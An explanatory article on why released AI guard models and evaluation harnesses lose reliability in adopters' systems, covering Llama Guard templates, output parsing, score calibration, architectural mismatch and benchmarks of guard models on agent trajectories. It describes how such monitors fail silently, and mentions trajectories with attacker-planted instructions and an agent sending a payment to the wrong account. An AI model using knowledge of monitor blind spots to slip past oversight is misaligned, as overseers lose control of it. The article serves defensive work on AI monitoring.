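# Why released AI safety tools often fail to transfer to adopters' systems

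## What a safety component expects from the system around it

AI safety components are models and programs that one organisation releases for others to build into their own systems. Guard models are language models that label prompts, responses or an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A guardrail combines a guard model or a simpler rule with the code that acts on its output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists the possible actions as allowing, blocking, logging, rerouting or escalating a request. An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on a test, scores the answers and reports the result.

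The adopter is the person or organisation that builds such a component into something else. The host system is the adopter's application, including its models, data, users and serving software. Even without an attacker, components that did well in their developer's tests often do worse in a host system, and some stop working without any visible sign. A guard model works as tested only if the software around it meets several conditions, most of which are easy to get slightly wrong.

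### Who releases them, and why others adopt them

Meta set the pattern for guard models with Llama Guard in December 2023. The *TRACE* benchmark (2026) covers 18 guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2. IBM releases Granite Guardian, and OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard. Evaluation harnesses include EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

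Building a guard model from scratch takes people to label data. For the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for harmful behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Adopters could already use hosted moderation services, but Inan and colleagues argued that these services did not separate the risks of what a user asks from the risks of what an assistant answers, that they enforced one fixed policy, and that adopters could not fine-tune them.

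*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), from Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories in Taiwan, gives an adopter's reasons for fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 for Taiwanese users instead of starting from scratch. The model already had safety training, fitted on a cheap 16-gigabyte GPU, and classified content without a slow reasoning step. The fine-tuned version scored 0.289 higher in F1 than the original. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the model catches.) That gain also measures how far the released model fell short on Taiwanese text, though Chinese is not among the eight languages Meta lists for it.

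Speed and privacy also affect the choice. The production team in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared models it could run locally, because closed models required sending requests to an outside server, and weighed performance against latency. Adopters who don't want to run a GPU can pay for a hosted model, such as Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, which costs $0.484 per million input tokens.

### One message through Llama Guard 3

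Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how to kill a process in Linux, and the chatbot explains the kill command. The company wants Llama Guard 3 to check the reply before the user sees it.

The host system first has to put the conversation into the model's chat template, the exact text layout and special tokens used for conversations in its training. Meta's documentation gives the full template. A marker opens the user's turn, and an instruction then names the speaker whose messages the model should judge. A list of harm categories and the conversation come next, each between plain-text tags. The template ends with an instruction to assess only the final message and reply in a set format.

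The host system supplies the messages, the speakers' labels and the choice of which speaker to judge. The adopter must leave out the chatbot's reply when checking the user's question, but include both when checking the reply. The role labels are "User" and "Agent", with capitals, unlike those in Llama 3.1's own format. Adopters of the text-only models must also delete an image marker from the published template.

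A model usually still runs with the wrong chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong control tokens. Raschka points out in *why prompt templates matter* that a model can still answer when the format is mismatched, but less reliably. A duplicated opening token or a stray newline changes the sequence the model receives and is hard for a person to spot.

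The category list, or taxonomy, runs from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of a code interpreter). Thirteen of the categories follow a list by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added the fourteenth, according to its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. The list is part of the prompt on every call, so an adopter can shorten it or rewrite the definitions to match its own policy, the written rules for what a deployment allows and forbids. To train the first Llama Guard for such edits, Inan and colleagues dropped categories from the training prompts and relabeled an example as safe when they had dropped every category it violated.

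If an adopter keeps the default list of categories, it will sometimes conflict with the deployment. For example, S6 covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and a pharmacy's chatbot is meant to give medical advice. Meta's wording also varies between sources. In the documentation, S12 covers depictions of nude adults and erotic descriptions, while the model card mentions only responses that contain erotica.

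The model then generates its verdict as text, which for the Linux reply is "safe". For a harmful reply it would be "unsafe" and, on the next line, one or more codes such as "S1,S2". At this step the host system supplies the hardware, the software that runs the model, and the settings for picking each token. Those settings can change the verdict. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 60 percent and the software draws tokens at random, three checks of the same message will return "unsafe" about twice and "safe" about once, as the Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC explained to other adopters in *Tutorial*.

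The adopter's code also has to parse the guard model's output. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard* marks content as invalid only if the output contains "unsafe", so an empty or garbled output passes as valid. A helper function in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, which serves a different guard model, instead returns "harmful" when parsing fails. The same module has a general parser that treats "yes" as unsafe, but NVIDIA warns adopters that its fact-checking guardrail uses "yes" to mean the opposite.

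Finally, the surrounding system needs a rule for acting on the guard model's verdict. In NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, a three-line rule makes the bot refuse and stops the flow if the verdict is not "allowed". The guard model doesn't determine this response, so an adopter could instead log the message and let it through.

### The score behind the word

The words "safe" and "unsafe" hide how close the call was. Before each token, a language model assigns every token v in its vocabulary a raw number z(v), and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

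p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

A message's score is the probability the guardrail assigns to "unsafe" at the position where its verdict begins. The adopter chooses a threshold, and the host system treats content that scores above it as unsafe. A threshold of 0.5 nearly always gives the same result as the generated word. At 0.2, the guardrail catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. LuisVasquezBSC got a score of about 0.00004 for the Linux reply, which is too low for the reply to be blocked at any sensible threshold.

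It is easy to read the wrong number as the unsafe score. The method in Meta's model card is to "look at the probability for the first token" and use it as the unsafe probability. Taken literally, this can give harmless content a high unsafe score, because the first token may be "safe". In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a thread about an earlier Llama Guard, ctdfuji asked for example code, and another user's script printed 0.9998 for the same Linux exchange, which was the probability of the token "safe".

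LuisVasquezBSC found another problem with Llama Guard 3. Its output starts with a blank line, so the first token is whitespace whether or not the message is harmful. The workaround is to add the blank line to the end of the prompt and read the probability of "unsafe" at the next position. In the thread that ctdfuji started, one user's script shows the number of the token "unsafe" as 39257, but a later reply offers code that looks up 39527. That code runs without an error but returns the probability of a different token.

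### Six interface assumptions

An interface assumption is something that must be true of the host system for a component to work as tested. Llama Guard 3 has six that matter here, and other guard models have the same six kinds of assumption with different specifics.

- Input form: which messages the component receives, in what template and under what speaker labels. In *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guard models on records of AI agents at work, the researchers had to put the record into the response slot for one Qwen3Guard model and into a single prompt message for its larger sibling.
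- Policy and taxonomy: what counts as unsafe, and under which names. ShieldGemma detects four categories of harm. For the comparison in *OwlSight* (2026), three guard models could take a custom policy through their own prompt format, while Qwen3Guard had to run with its fixed taxonomy.
- Output form: how the verdict arrives. The *RePolicy* researchers read ShieldGemma's verdict from token probabilities and every other guard model's from generated text. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and Chu and colleagues note that somebody downstream still has to decide what to do with it.
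- Meaning of the score: which quantity the number is. The method in *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" among the likeliest first tokens, and separately those of "No". A 0.7 from this model and a 0.7 from Llama Guard are different quantities, and neither need mean that 70 percent of such messages are unsafe. Calibration error measures that last gap: the average distance between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.
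- Runtime: hardware, numerical precision, serving software and the length of text that fits. Current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take seconds per check without a GPU, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Precision may matter little: when Meta compressed Llama Guard 3 to 8-bit numbers, F1 on English responses went from 0.939 to 0.936 in its own tests.
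- Version: which release of the model, template and libraries. NVIDIA's integration guide still configures the first Llama Guard, whose category codes begin with O where Llama Guard 3 has S. Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3, yet the markers around each turn differ, so an adopter who had typed the old template by hand would send the new model the wrong ones. Version drift is any change over time, in a component or in what it depends on, that alters results the adopter relied on.

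### The same steps in an evaluation harness

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, distinguishes the benchmark, which fixes the tasks, data and correct answers, from the harness, which carries out the measurement. In a harness, the benchmark's reference answers and scoring rules therefore replace the policy and taxonomy. The other five assumptions apply unchanged.

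lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* sets out the order of work. A template turns each row of the dataset into a prompt. The model returns either text or the probabilities of given answers. A filter extracts the answer from the text, a scorer compares it with the reference, and the harness averages the results into a report.

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the harness applies a model's chat template when the adopter sets a flag, so two people can run the same test on the same model with different prompts. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, need answer probabilities, and the harness does not support them on endpoints that accept only chat messages.

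Answer extraction is the fragile part. lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters* gives an example arithmetic test whose filter keeps the first run of digits in the reply. If a model replies that 3 plus 4 is 7, the filter keeps the 3 and the scorer marks it wrong. If the model writes "seven", the filter finds no digits and the scorer returns 0.0 without an error. The test also stops generation at the first newline, so a model that opened every reply with a blank line, as Llama Guard 3 does, would score zero throughout and be indistinguishable in the report from a model that cannot add.

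### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the program. Zhao and colleagues cite a user of lm-evaluation-harness whose run across several GPUs ended in an assertion error. The error was a nuisance, but the user knew at once that there was no result to rely on.

In a silent failure, the program keeps running but returns wrong verdicts. MarktHart, in *Given example code results in S1*, ran the example code that came with Llama Guard 2 and got S1 (violent crimes) for content that should have been "safe". The maintainers reproduced the error, traced it to the way the example built the prompt, and reported a fix. MarktHart could notice the error because it flagged safe content as unsafe; if the same bug had pushed verdicts towards "safe", the example's output would have looked correct.

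A guard model's dangerous errors are the ones where it wrongly returns "safe", and these are hard to spot in ordinary traffic because most of it is safe. Chu and colleagues built a dataset to resemble the mix in real conversations, and 7.18 percent of it is unsafe. A guard model that returned "safe" for everything would be right on almost 93 percent of that dataset, and its logs would look plausible to an adopter who only glanced at them. Users complain when a guardrail blocks a harmless question, but they have little reason to report a harmful answer that they asked for.

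Whether a wrongly high or a wrongly low score is more dangerous in an evaluation harness depends on the test. If a fault makes a capable model score zero at arithmetic, somebody will probably investigate, but a zero on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon looks like good news, so the fault may go unnoticed. Partial faults are even harder to notice because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they can show up as small shifts in an average. Only 8.8 percent of the harnesses in their study can alert users when a score gets worse between runs.

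Host code can also hide a failure by catching the error and letting the message through. Adopters can instead add checks that stop the program. *RePolicy*, for example, required exactly 7,369 readable verdicts from every guard model, with the right identifiers in the right order, before computing any results. A check like this catches missing and garbled output, but not a well-formed "safe" verdict that is wrong, which a faulty template or an ill-fitting category list can produce.

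## Theory: why parts that work alone fail when reused

Software engineers ran into this problem long before guard models were released. In the early 1990s, a team at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build Aesop, a program that generates design tools for software architects, from four existing pieces of software: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a program that broadcasts events between tools, and a mechanism that lets one program call procedures in another (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, *Architectural Mismatch*, 1995). The team chose pieces that earlier projects had used and that suited its own machines and compilers, and it had the source code for all four.

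The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was huge and slow. Saving a diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes at first.

### Architectural mismatch

The pieces had run well in the team's initial tests, but problems arose from what each one needed from the rest of the system. Three of them each had their own event loop, the code that waits for something to happen and decides what runs next, and these loops were incompatible. The team had to reverse-engineer one loop and modify it to check for another's events, and ran out of time to adapt the third.

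Garlan and colleagues named this problem architectural mismatch. Reusable parts are built on conflicting assumptions about the system around them, and those assumptions are almost always implicit. They sorted the assumptions into four classes, each of which has a rough counterpart in a system that uses a guard model.

| Class of assumption | What went wrong in Aesop | Counterpart with a guard model |
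|---|---|---|
| Components: what a part needs beneath it, and which part is in control | The event broadcaster forced every tool to include a graphics library, even tools with no screen interface | The guard model needs a GPU to answer quickly |
| Connectors: how parts exchange data, and in what form | The tools used pointers to database objects, so every database call needed a translation, which became the worst bottleneck | The verdict arrives as text, and the host code needs a yes or no |
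| Overall structure: which parts exist and which communicate | The database locked tools out of each other's work, so cooperating tools could deadlock | The template has places for a user and an assistant, but the host runs an agent that calls other tools |
| Construction: the order in which people build and combine the parts | Several pieces generated code that the others had to be rebuilt around | A template typed by hand stays the same when the adopter installs a newer model |

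Two of Llama Guard 3's interface assumptions, the policy and the meaning of the score, have no obvious place in this scheme. A guard model's verdict is right or wrong only relative to a policy, while a database returns the same record whatever its user considers harmful. Aesop's problems were also mostly easy to notice. The team knew for two years that it had no working system, but an adopter with a mismatched guard model may believe that it is working correctly.

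Aesop is a single project, diagnosed by the people who ran it. They considered whether they were just poor system builders, but rejected that explanation because they suspected that others had met the same difficulties. In a 2009 retrospective with the same main title, *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom), they added that the parts had been designed for reuse and that they had used them as advertised. That makes incompetence less likely, but they had no second team to compare with.

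The retrospective also reports much successful reuse. By 2009, developers were reusing thousands of lines of other people's code for every line they wrote. It credits common standards and narrower fields of application, which settle many assumptions in advance, but still calls architectural documentation "impoverished at best". It also extends the problem of mismatch to running systems, whose parts and standards change after deployment.

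### The assumption as part of the promise

Computer scientists write such conditions down as an assume-guarantee contract. This is a pair (A, G), where A states what must be true of a component's surroundings and G states what the component will do if A is true. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation is one that satisfies

A ⇒ G,

which reads "if A, then G". Such a statement is true whenever A is false. If a host system violates A, the component therefore satisfies its contract whatever it outputs. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines an implementation as a component that delivers G in every environment that meets A. A developer's test usually covers one environment, so it supports the promise elsewhere only to the extent that other environments are like that one.

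Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 1,000 unsafe messages, and it flags 900. The contract might be:

- A: the message arrives in the chat template used in training, the adopter's policy treats the same things as unsafe, and unsafe messages are about as hard to recognise as those in the test.
- G: the guard model flags 90 percent of unsafe messages.

An adopter then connects the guard model to a website and a mobile app. The website uses the right template, but the app's programmer typed the template by hand and got it wrong. Let q be the share of unsafe messages for which A holds, and r the guard model's recall on the rest. Then

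recall in the host system = 0.9q + r(1 − q).

The 0.9 comes from the developer's test, and the adopter can estimate q from its traffic, but neither has measured r. If 60 percent of unsafe messages come through the website, overall recall is 0.54 + 0.4r, which could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. If A holds for no messages, q is zero and recall could be anything from 0 to 1, so the developer's test result guarantees nothing about the new host. The model probably keeps some of its skill with a wrong template, but the adopter has to measure how much.

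Contracts for systems with learned parts use probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying such systems, adds up the probabilities of all runs that satisfy A ⇒ G. For single messages in the example, this gives 94 percent even if the guard model misses every unsafe message from the app. The website contributes 54 percentage points, and the app contributes all of its 40 because a message that violates A automatically satisfies A ⇒ G. An adopter therefore also needs to know how often A holds.

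The mathematics of contracts also helps to specify an adapter, the code that translates between a component's input and output formats and those the host system uses. An operation called the quotient takes the contract the adopter wants for the whole system and the contract of the existing component, and derives what the adapter must do. Here the adapter must put the app's messages into the right template and pass the verdict on correctly, but it can't make those messages any easier to recognise.

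People disagree about how much a written contract would help. After a fault in software reused from Ariane 4 caused the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) concluded in *Put it in the contract* that "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly." They thought a language and method with built-in contracts would probably have prevented the crash, but admitted that such judgements are risky after the fact. Ken Garlington took the article to be presenting contracts as the remedy and criticised it at length. Jézéquel replied that its aim had been much less ambitious.

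### Why the assumptions are hard to write down

With machine learning, it may be impossible to state A completely. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that people use machine learning precisely where they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without relying on outside data. The condition that messages be "about as hard to recognise as those in the test" also relies on outside data, and no programmer can check it by reading the code.

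Technical debt is the extra work that developers face later because they got software working quickly. Sculley and colleagues at Google describe a hidden form of it in the connections between parts, where ordinary code checks don't find it. One source is glue code, which moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. They write that a mature system might end up with at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent glue code, though these figures illustrate their experience and aren't from a count. Glue code also ties a system to one package's peculiarities, so testing alternatives takes a lot of work. They therefore recommend putting packages behind a common interface.

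Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. A company can limit them internally with access controls. But the developer of a guard model that anyone can download may never learn who most of its adopters are, so the developer cannot warn them about a change or find out what the change would break.

Improving a model can break the systems that use it. If the model's scores are consistently wrong, adopters tune their systems to the error, and an unannounced correction can then disrupt them. Suppose an adopter finds that a guard model scores harmful messages at only about 0.3, and sets the blocking threshold at 0.2. A better-calibrated version might move ordinary messages across the threshold, changing what gets blocked even though the adopter's own code is the same. Sculley and colleagues warn that an update can invalidate any threshold set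 by hand. They also object to passing predictions around as bare numbers, with no record of what they mean. The 0.9998 for the Linux exchange, for example, is easy to mistake for an unsafe score.

### Assumptions about people

A component can depend on its social setting as well as on other software. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a "portability trap", in which designers reuse a system built for one social setting in another, where it misleads or does harm. They mainly discuss software meant to make fair decisions about people. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical standards, but had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

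Similarly, the developer of a tool that rates defendants' risk of missing a court hearing might guarantee that racial disparity stays below some limit if courts use certain thresholds. When a judge follows the tool only some of the time, the effective threshold changes, and the guarantee may no longer hold even though the software is the same. A guardrail that escalates doubtful messages also depends on people, so its test results mean little if the adopter has nobody to review those messages.

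Selbst and colleagues argue that the more closely designers fit a system to one court or employer, the less portable it becomes, even between courts. They doubt that retraining on local data solves this, because retraining treats a new setting as only a change in the statistics of inputs and labels. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for guard models when settings differ mainly in language. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 for Taiwanese users raised its F1 considerably, though fine-tuning would not supply the missing reviewers.

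*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues more broadly that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked or answered about a model alone. Its clearest example is a phishing email, which may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse ordinary marketing too. A guard model that reads only the email has the same problem, however well it reads, because the email does not show what is on the linked page.

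The essay mainly concerns misuse and says its argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures. It also acknowledges that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any context. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A developer's test should transfer better for content that nearly every adopter forbids than for medical advice, which some adopters forbid and others sell.

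*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners on open AI and safety. It describes safety as a property of systems at least as much as of models, and lists poor interoperability between safety tools as one of the difficulties developers face. Kapoor is a co-author, so the report's support for the essay is not fully independent.

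### Mismatch or a weak component?

If the theory is right, failures should cluster where parts connect, and most should come from unstated assumptions. Zhao and colleagues found 41.4 percent of reported harness issues at the stage that connects outside models, data and scoring judges. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because if most of a system's code connects parts, most faults will occur there even if every line is equally likely to be wrong.

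The best-known evidence about unstated assumptions comes from Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. They interviewed 20 practitioners about examples of mismatch, their consequences, and the information that would have prevented them. Two researchers judged every example separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. The interviews yielded 140 mismatches and 232 pieces of missing information, of which 36 percent concerned the trained model, 16 percent the environment it ran in and 15 percent its task and purpose. For the trained model, people most often lacked test cases and specifications. When software engineers did receive test data, it often left out faulty inputs and gave exact answers where an acceptable range would have been more useful.

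Lewis and colleagues then collected 31 survey responses, 15 of them from interviewees. Respondents rated nearly all the kinds of information as important or very important. Measurements from the running system drew the most "not important" answers, even though interviewees had given 20 examples of problems caused by lacking them. The researchers attributed this mismatch to how few respondents operate such systems.

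The study is a useful list of what people forget to tell each other, but it cannot show that unshared information is the main cause of failure. It included a case only if sharing information would have prevented the failure, which excluded, for example, a team that had too little data to train its model properly. Other evidence suggests that unshared information is not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues traced more harness issues to missing features (24.3 percent) than to gaps in documentation (20.3 percent). The wrong S1 verdict from Llama Guard 2 came from the example code published with the model, whose maintainers had every reason to know the template.

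The rival explanation is that the component was never very good. A guard model may do well on its developer's test because the test is easy or resembles the training data, then do badly on almost anything new. In that case the adopter has installed it correctly and is seeing its real quality.

An adopter can test whether the interface or the model is at fault. The adopter collects new messages of the kind the developer says the model handles, has people label them under the developer's policy, and runs them through the same model in both the developer's set-up and the host system. If recall is 0.88 in the developer's set-up and 0.55 in the host system, the interface is at fault, and restoring the developer's template, category list and threshold one at a time should locate the problem. If recall is about 0.55 in both, the model is weak. Labelling the messages again under the adopter's policy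 would show how much of any remaining disagreement is about what counts as unsafe.

The two causes can overlap. A model that fails because of one stray newline is mismatched but also fragile, and a developer could reasonably have trained it on varied templates. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if A includes the condition that messages resemble the test, because any failure on new messages then counts as a violated assumption and no component can ever be judged weak. To keep the theory testable, A should contain only conditions that an adopter can check before seeing the results.

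## Experiments that change the form of the input to a guard model

A leak of customer data can appear in a user's request, in a chatbot's reply, or as one tool call in a long log of an AI agent's work. Most guard models learn from prompts and replies, but adopters may want to check agent logs too. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, measured how guard models perform on inputs unlike those in their training. They describe an input along six dimensions:

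- Target: what the guard model judges, such as a request, a reply or an agent's behaviour.
- Interaction: a single message, a long conversation or a series of tool calls.
- Agency: who acts, from a lone user to several agents that divide the work.
- Context: how much of the surrounding record the guard model receives.
- Policy: a fixed taxonomy, or rules supplied along with the input.
- Serialisation: how software writes the record out as text, for example as a chat transcript or a structured tool log.

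They call an input unseen if it differs from the training data on any one of these. Under this broad definition, a new set of rules counts as a change of interface, just as a new log format does.

### Scores on three unfamiliar test sets

ATBench consists of trajectories, which are complete records of agents at work. PolicyGuardBench, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), pairs a trajectory with a written policy, and the guard model must judge whether the agent broke it. DynaBench, from *DynaGuard* (2025), also supplies its own rules with each example.

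The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has an F1 of 75 to 85 out of 100 on four familiar prompt sets, with a calibration error below 8 percentage points. The table gives F1 on the three new sets, with calibration error in brackets.

| Guard model | Main training material | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
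| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Prompts and replies | 8.3 (35.0) | 8.0 (37.6) | 70.4 (15.4) |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent trajectories | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Trajectories with a policy | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| DynaGuard-4B | User-defined policies | 60.5 (22.0) | 59.3 (45.7) | 75.5 (19.4) |
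| UniGuard-0.6B | One case in several forms | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |

The scores show that adopters can't assume a guard model that does well on prompts will do well on other interfaces. They don't establish Pham and colleagues' broader conclusion that a guard model trained on one interface often fails on others even when the harm is identical, because the harm differed across these test sets and two of them also changed the rules.

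On DynaBench, the same text can be safe or unsafe depending on the policy that comes with it. *LPG* (2026) demonstrates this by deleting the violated policies from 30 percent of the unsafe examples, which changes the correct answer to "safe". A guard model that applies its own taxonomy may therefore be marked wrong for an answer that is correct under that taxonomy. Scores also vary with the set-up. *LPG* reports an F1 of 69.9 for DynaGuard-4B on the original DynaBench, against 75.5 in the table, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better.

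### What else changes in ATBench

ATBench appears to change much more than the form of the input, although Pham and colleagues classify it as a new serialisation. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe, averaging nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. Five reviewers then checked all the labels. Some trajectories contain instructions planted by an attacker, while in others the agent simply makes a mistake.

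In one of the unsafe trajectories, a user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The agent looks up the account, which belongs to "Global Payouts Inc", and sends the money anyway. This is a serious error, but it is hard to place in Llama Guard 3's harm categories. ATBench also counts wasteful spending and skipped procedures as unsafe.

Li and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard in the models' own templates, which ask for a verdict on only the assistant's last message. The ATBench label covers the whole trajectory, so the text being judged differs too. If the error happened four steps earlier and the last message is a polite confirmation, "safe" can be the correct answer to the template's question even though the trajectory is labeled unsafe.

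Llama Guard 3's errors fit this explanation. Its precision was 85.7 percent and its recall 3.8 percent, so it was usually right when it flagged a trajectory but caught only about 19 of the 497 unsafe ones. PolicyGuard-4B's score of 7.1 on ATBench, which provides no written policy with the trajectory, also fits. Its developers trained it on agent trajectories, so unfamiliarity with trajectories in general cannot explain the low score, although a different log layout might.

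Small models seem to need training to judge trajectories with any template, including one that asks the right question. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, whether the agent had taken any unsafe action in the whole trajectory. It caught 6.4 percent of the unsafe trajectories. A version of AgentDoG based on the same model, but trained on trajectories, caught 88.9 percent.

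*HINTBench* (2026) covers errors that agents make without an attacker. It includes 60 trajectories reconstructed from real cases, 30 of them unsafe. Neither Qwen3Guard-8B nor ShieldGemma-9B caught any of the unsafe ones. The sample is small, but this result makes it less likely that the low scores come only from ATBench's synthetic data.

An adopter should therefore not use these guard models unchanged to monitor agents. It is still unclear how much of the failure comes from the layout of the text. To isolate the effect of layout, researchers would have to write the same harm as both a chat and a log, and keep the policy and the thing being judged the same. In practice, form and policy tend to change together. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) reports that ATBench's developers extended it to the agent programs OpenClaw and Codex mainly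 by customising the taxonomy.

### When the guard model is confident and wrong

Many host systems act on confident verdicts automatically and send uncertain cases to people. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. To measure calibration error, researchers sort N verdicts into bins B₁ to B_M by stated confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) gives the standard formula:

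ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B's calibration error on ATBench was 49.2 points. With an F1 of 9.8, it must have missed nearly all the unsafe trajectories, and if it returned "safe" for almost everything, it was right about half the time. Its average confidence would then have been close to 99 percent. A host system that sent verdicts below 90 percent confidence to reviewers would send very few, and the reviewers would have no reason to suspect a problem. A guard model with low confidence in correct verdicts would instead fill the review queue with easy cases.

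Guard models also make confident errors on ordinary safety benchmarks, not just on unfamiliar input. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90 percent confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but had a substantially higher rate of these errors than the best-calibrated model. An adopter who chooses a guard model by F1 alone can easily miss this difference.

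### Training on several forms of one case

Pham and colleagues tried to fix both problems by training a guard model on the same cases in different forms. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs. The rewrites and the original prompts and replies came to 8,482 examples, which they used to fine-tune Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B into UniGuard-0.6B.

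The training minimises a sum of three losses. The first is ordinary classification loss, which penalises wrong labels. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls together the model's internal representations of a case in its different forms and pushes other cases away. If z_i is the representation of example i, and p is another form of the same case with the same label, the loss for that pair is

−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / 0.07) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / 0.07) ],

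where a runs over the valid comparison examples in the batch. The loss is small when z_i is closer to z_p than to the rest.

The third is a calibration loss. Let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on one form, and r the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other forms of that case. The loss is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If the model is 95 percent confident about a log but assigns only 60 percent probability to the correct label on the matching prompt and conversation, the excess is 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.30, and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The penalty for underconfidence of the same size is half as large, because a reviewer can still catch an uncertain case.

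After the new training, F1 rose by an average of 45.1 points across the three new test sets, and calibration error fell by 35.4. F1 on the familiar prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 on average.

Ablations, which test the method with parts removed, show that most of the gain in F1 came from fine-tuning on the varied examples with classification loss alone. This raised average F1 from the original model's 23.6 to 55.7, and adding the other two losses raised it to 68.7. Removing only the calibration loss hardly changed F1 but raised calibration error to between 25 and 38 points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a finished model's scores without retraining it, left an average calibration error of 18.5 points, compared with 7.9 for the full method.

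The ATBench result is less impressive than it looks. A rule that flagged every trajectory would have a precision of 0.497 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.497 × 1 / (0.497 + 1) = 0.664.

UniGuard's overall F1 is also 66.4, no better than the simple rule's. Pham and colleagues do not report its precision or recall. Its F1 rises to 75.0 on the cases where it is most confident, so its scores probably carry some information.

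The training data was also closer to ATBench than "unseen" implies. The generated agent logs cover 14 kinds of failure, including wasteful use of resources, that match ATBench's 14 one for one. UniGuard could therefore learn ATBench's criteria for unsafe behavior as well as how to read a log.

The researchers also tested how well a confidence threshold carries over to new test sets. They chose a threshold at which the model would decide at least 80 percent of the development cases itself, then applied it to the new sets. The model decided 73 to 78 percent of cases with the calibration loss, but only 34 to 42 percent without it. On ATBench, adding the calibration loss would cut the number of cases for human review from about 659 to 267 per 1,000. But the version without it had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, 87.5 against 75.0. An adopter with plenty of reviewers might reasonably prefer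 that version, and only a comparison at equal reviewer workload would show which version's confidence scores are more useful.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their data is small and synthetic, and they don't claim that UniGuard will work with new tools, policies or kinds of harm.

### Retrieved documents in the prompt

Many chatbots look up documents and paste them into the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the host system passes this prompt to the guard model, the guard model receives several pages of reference text along with the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added text changes the guard model's verdict. The question and the policy stay the same, so this test isolates a change of input better than the ATBench comparison does.

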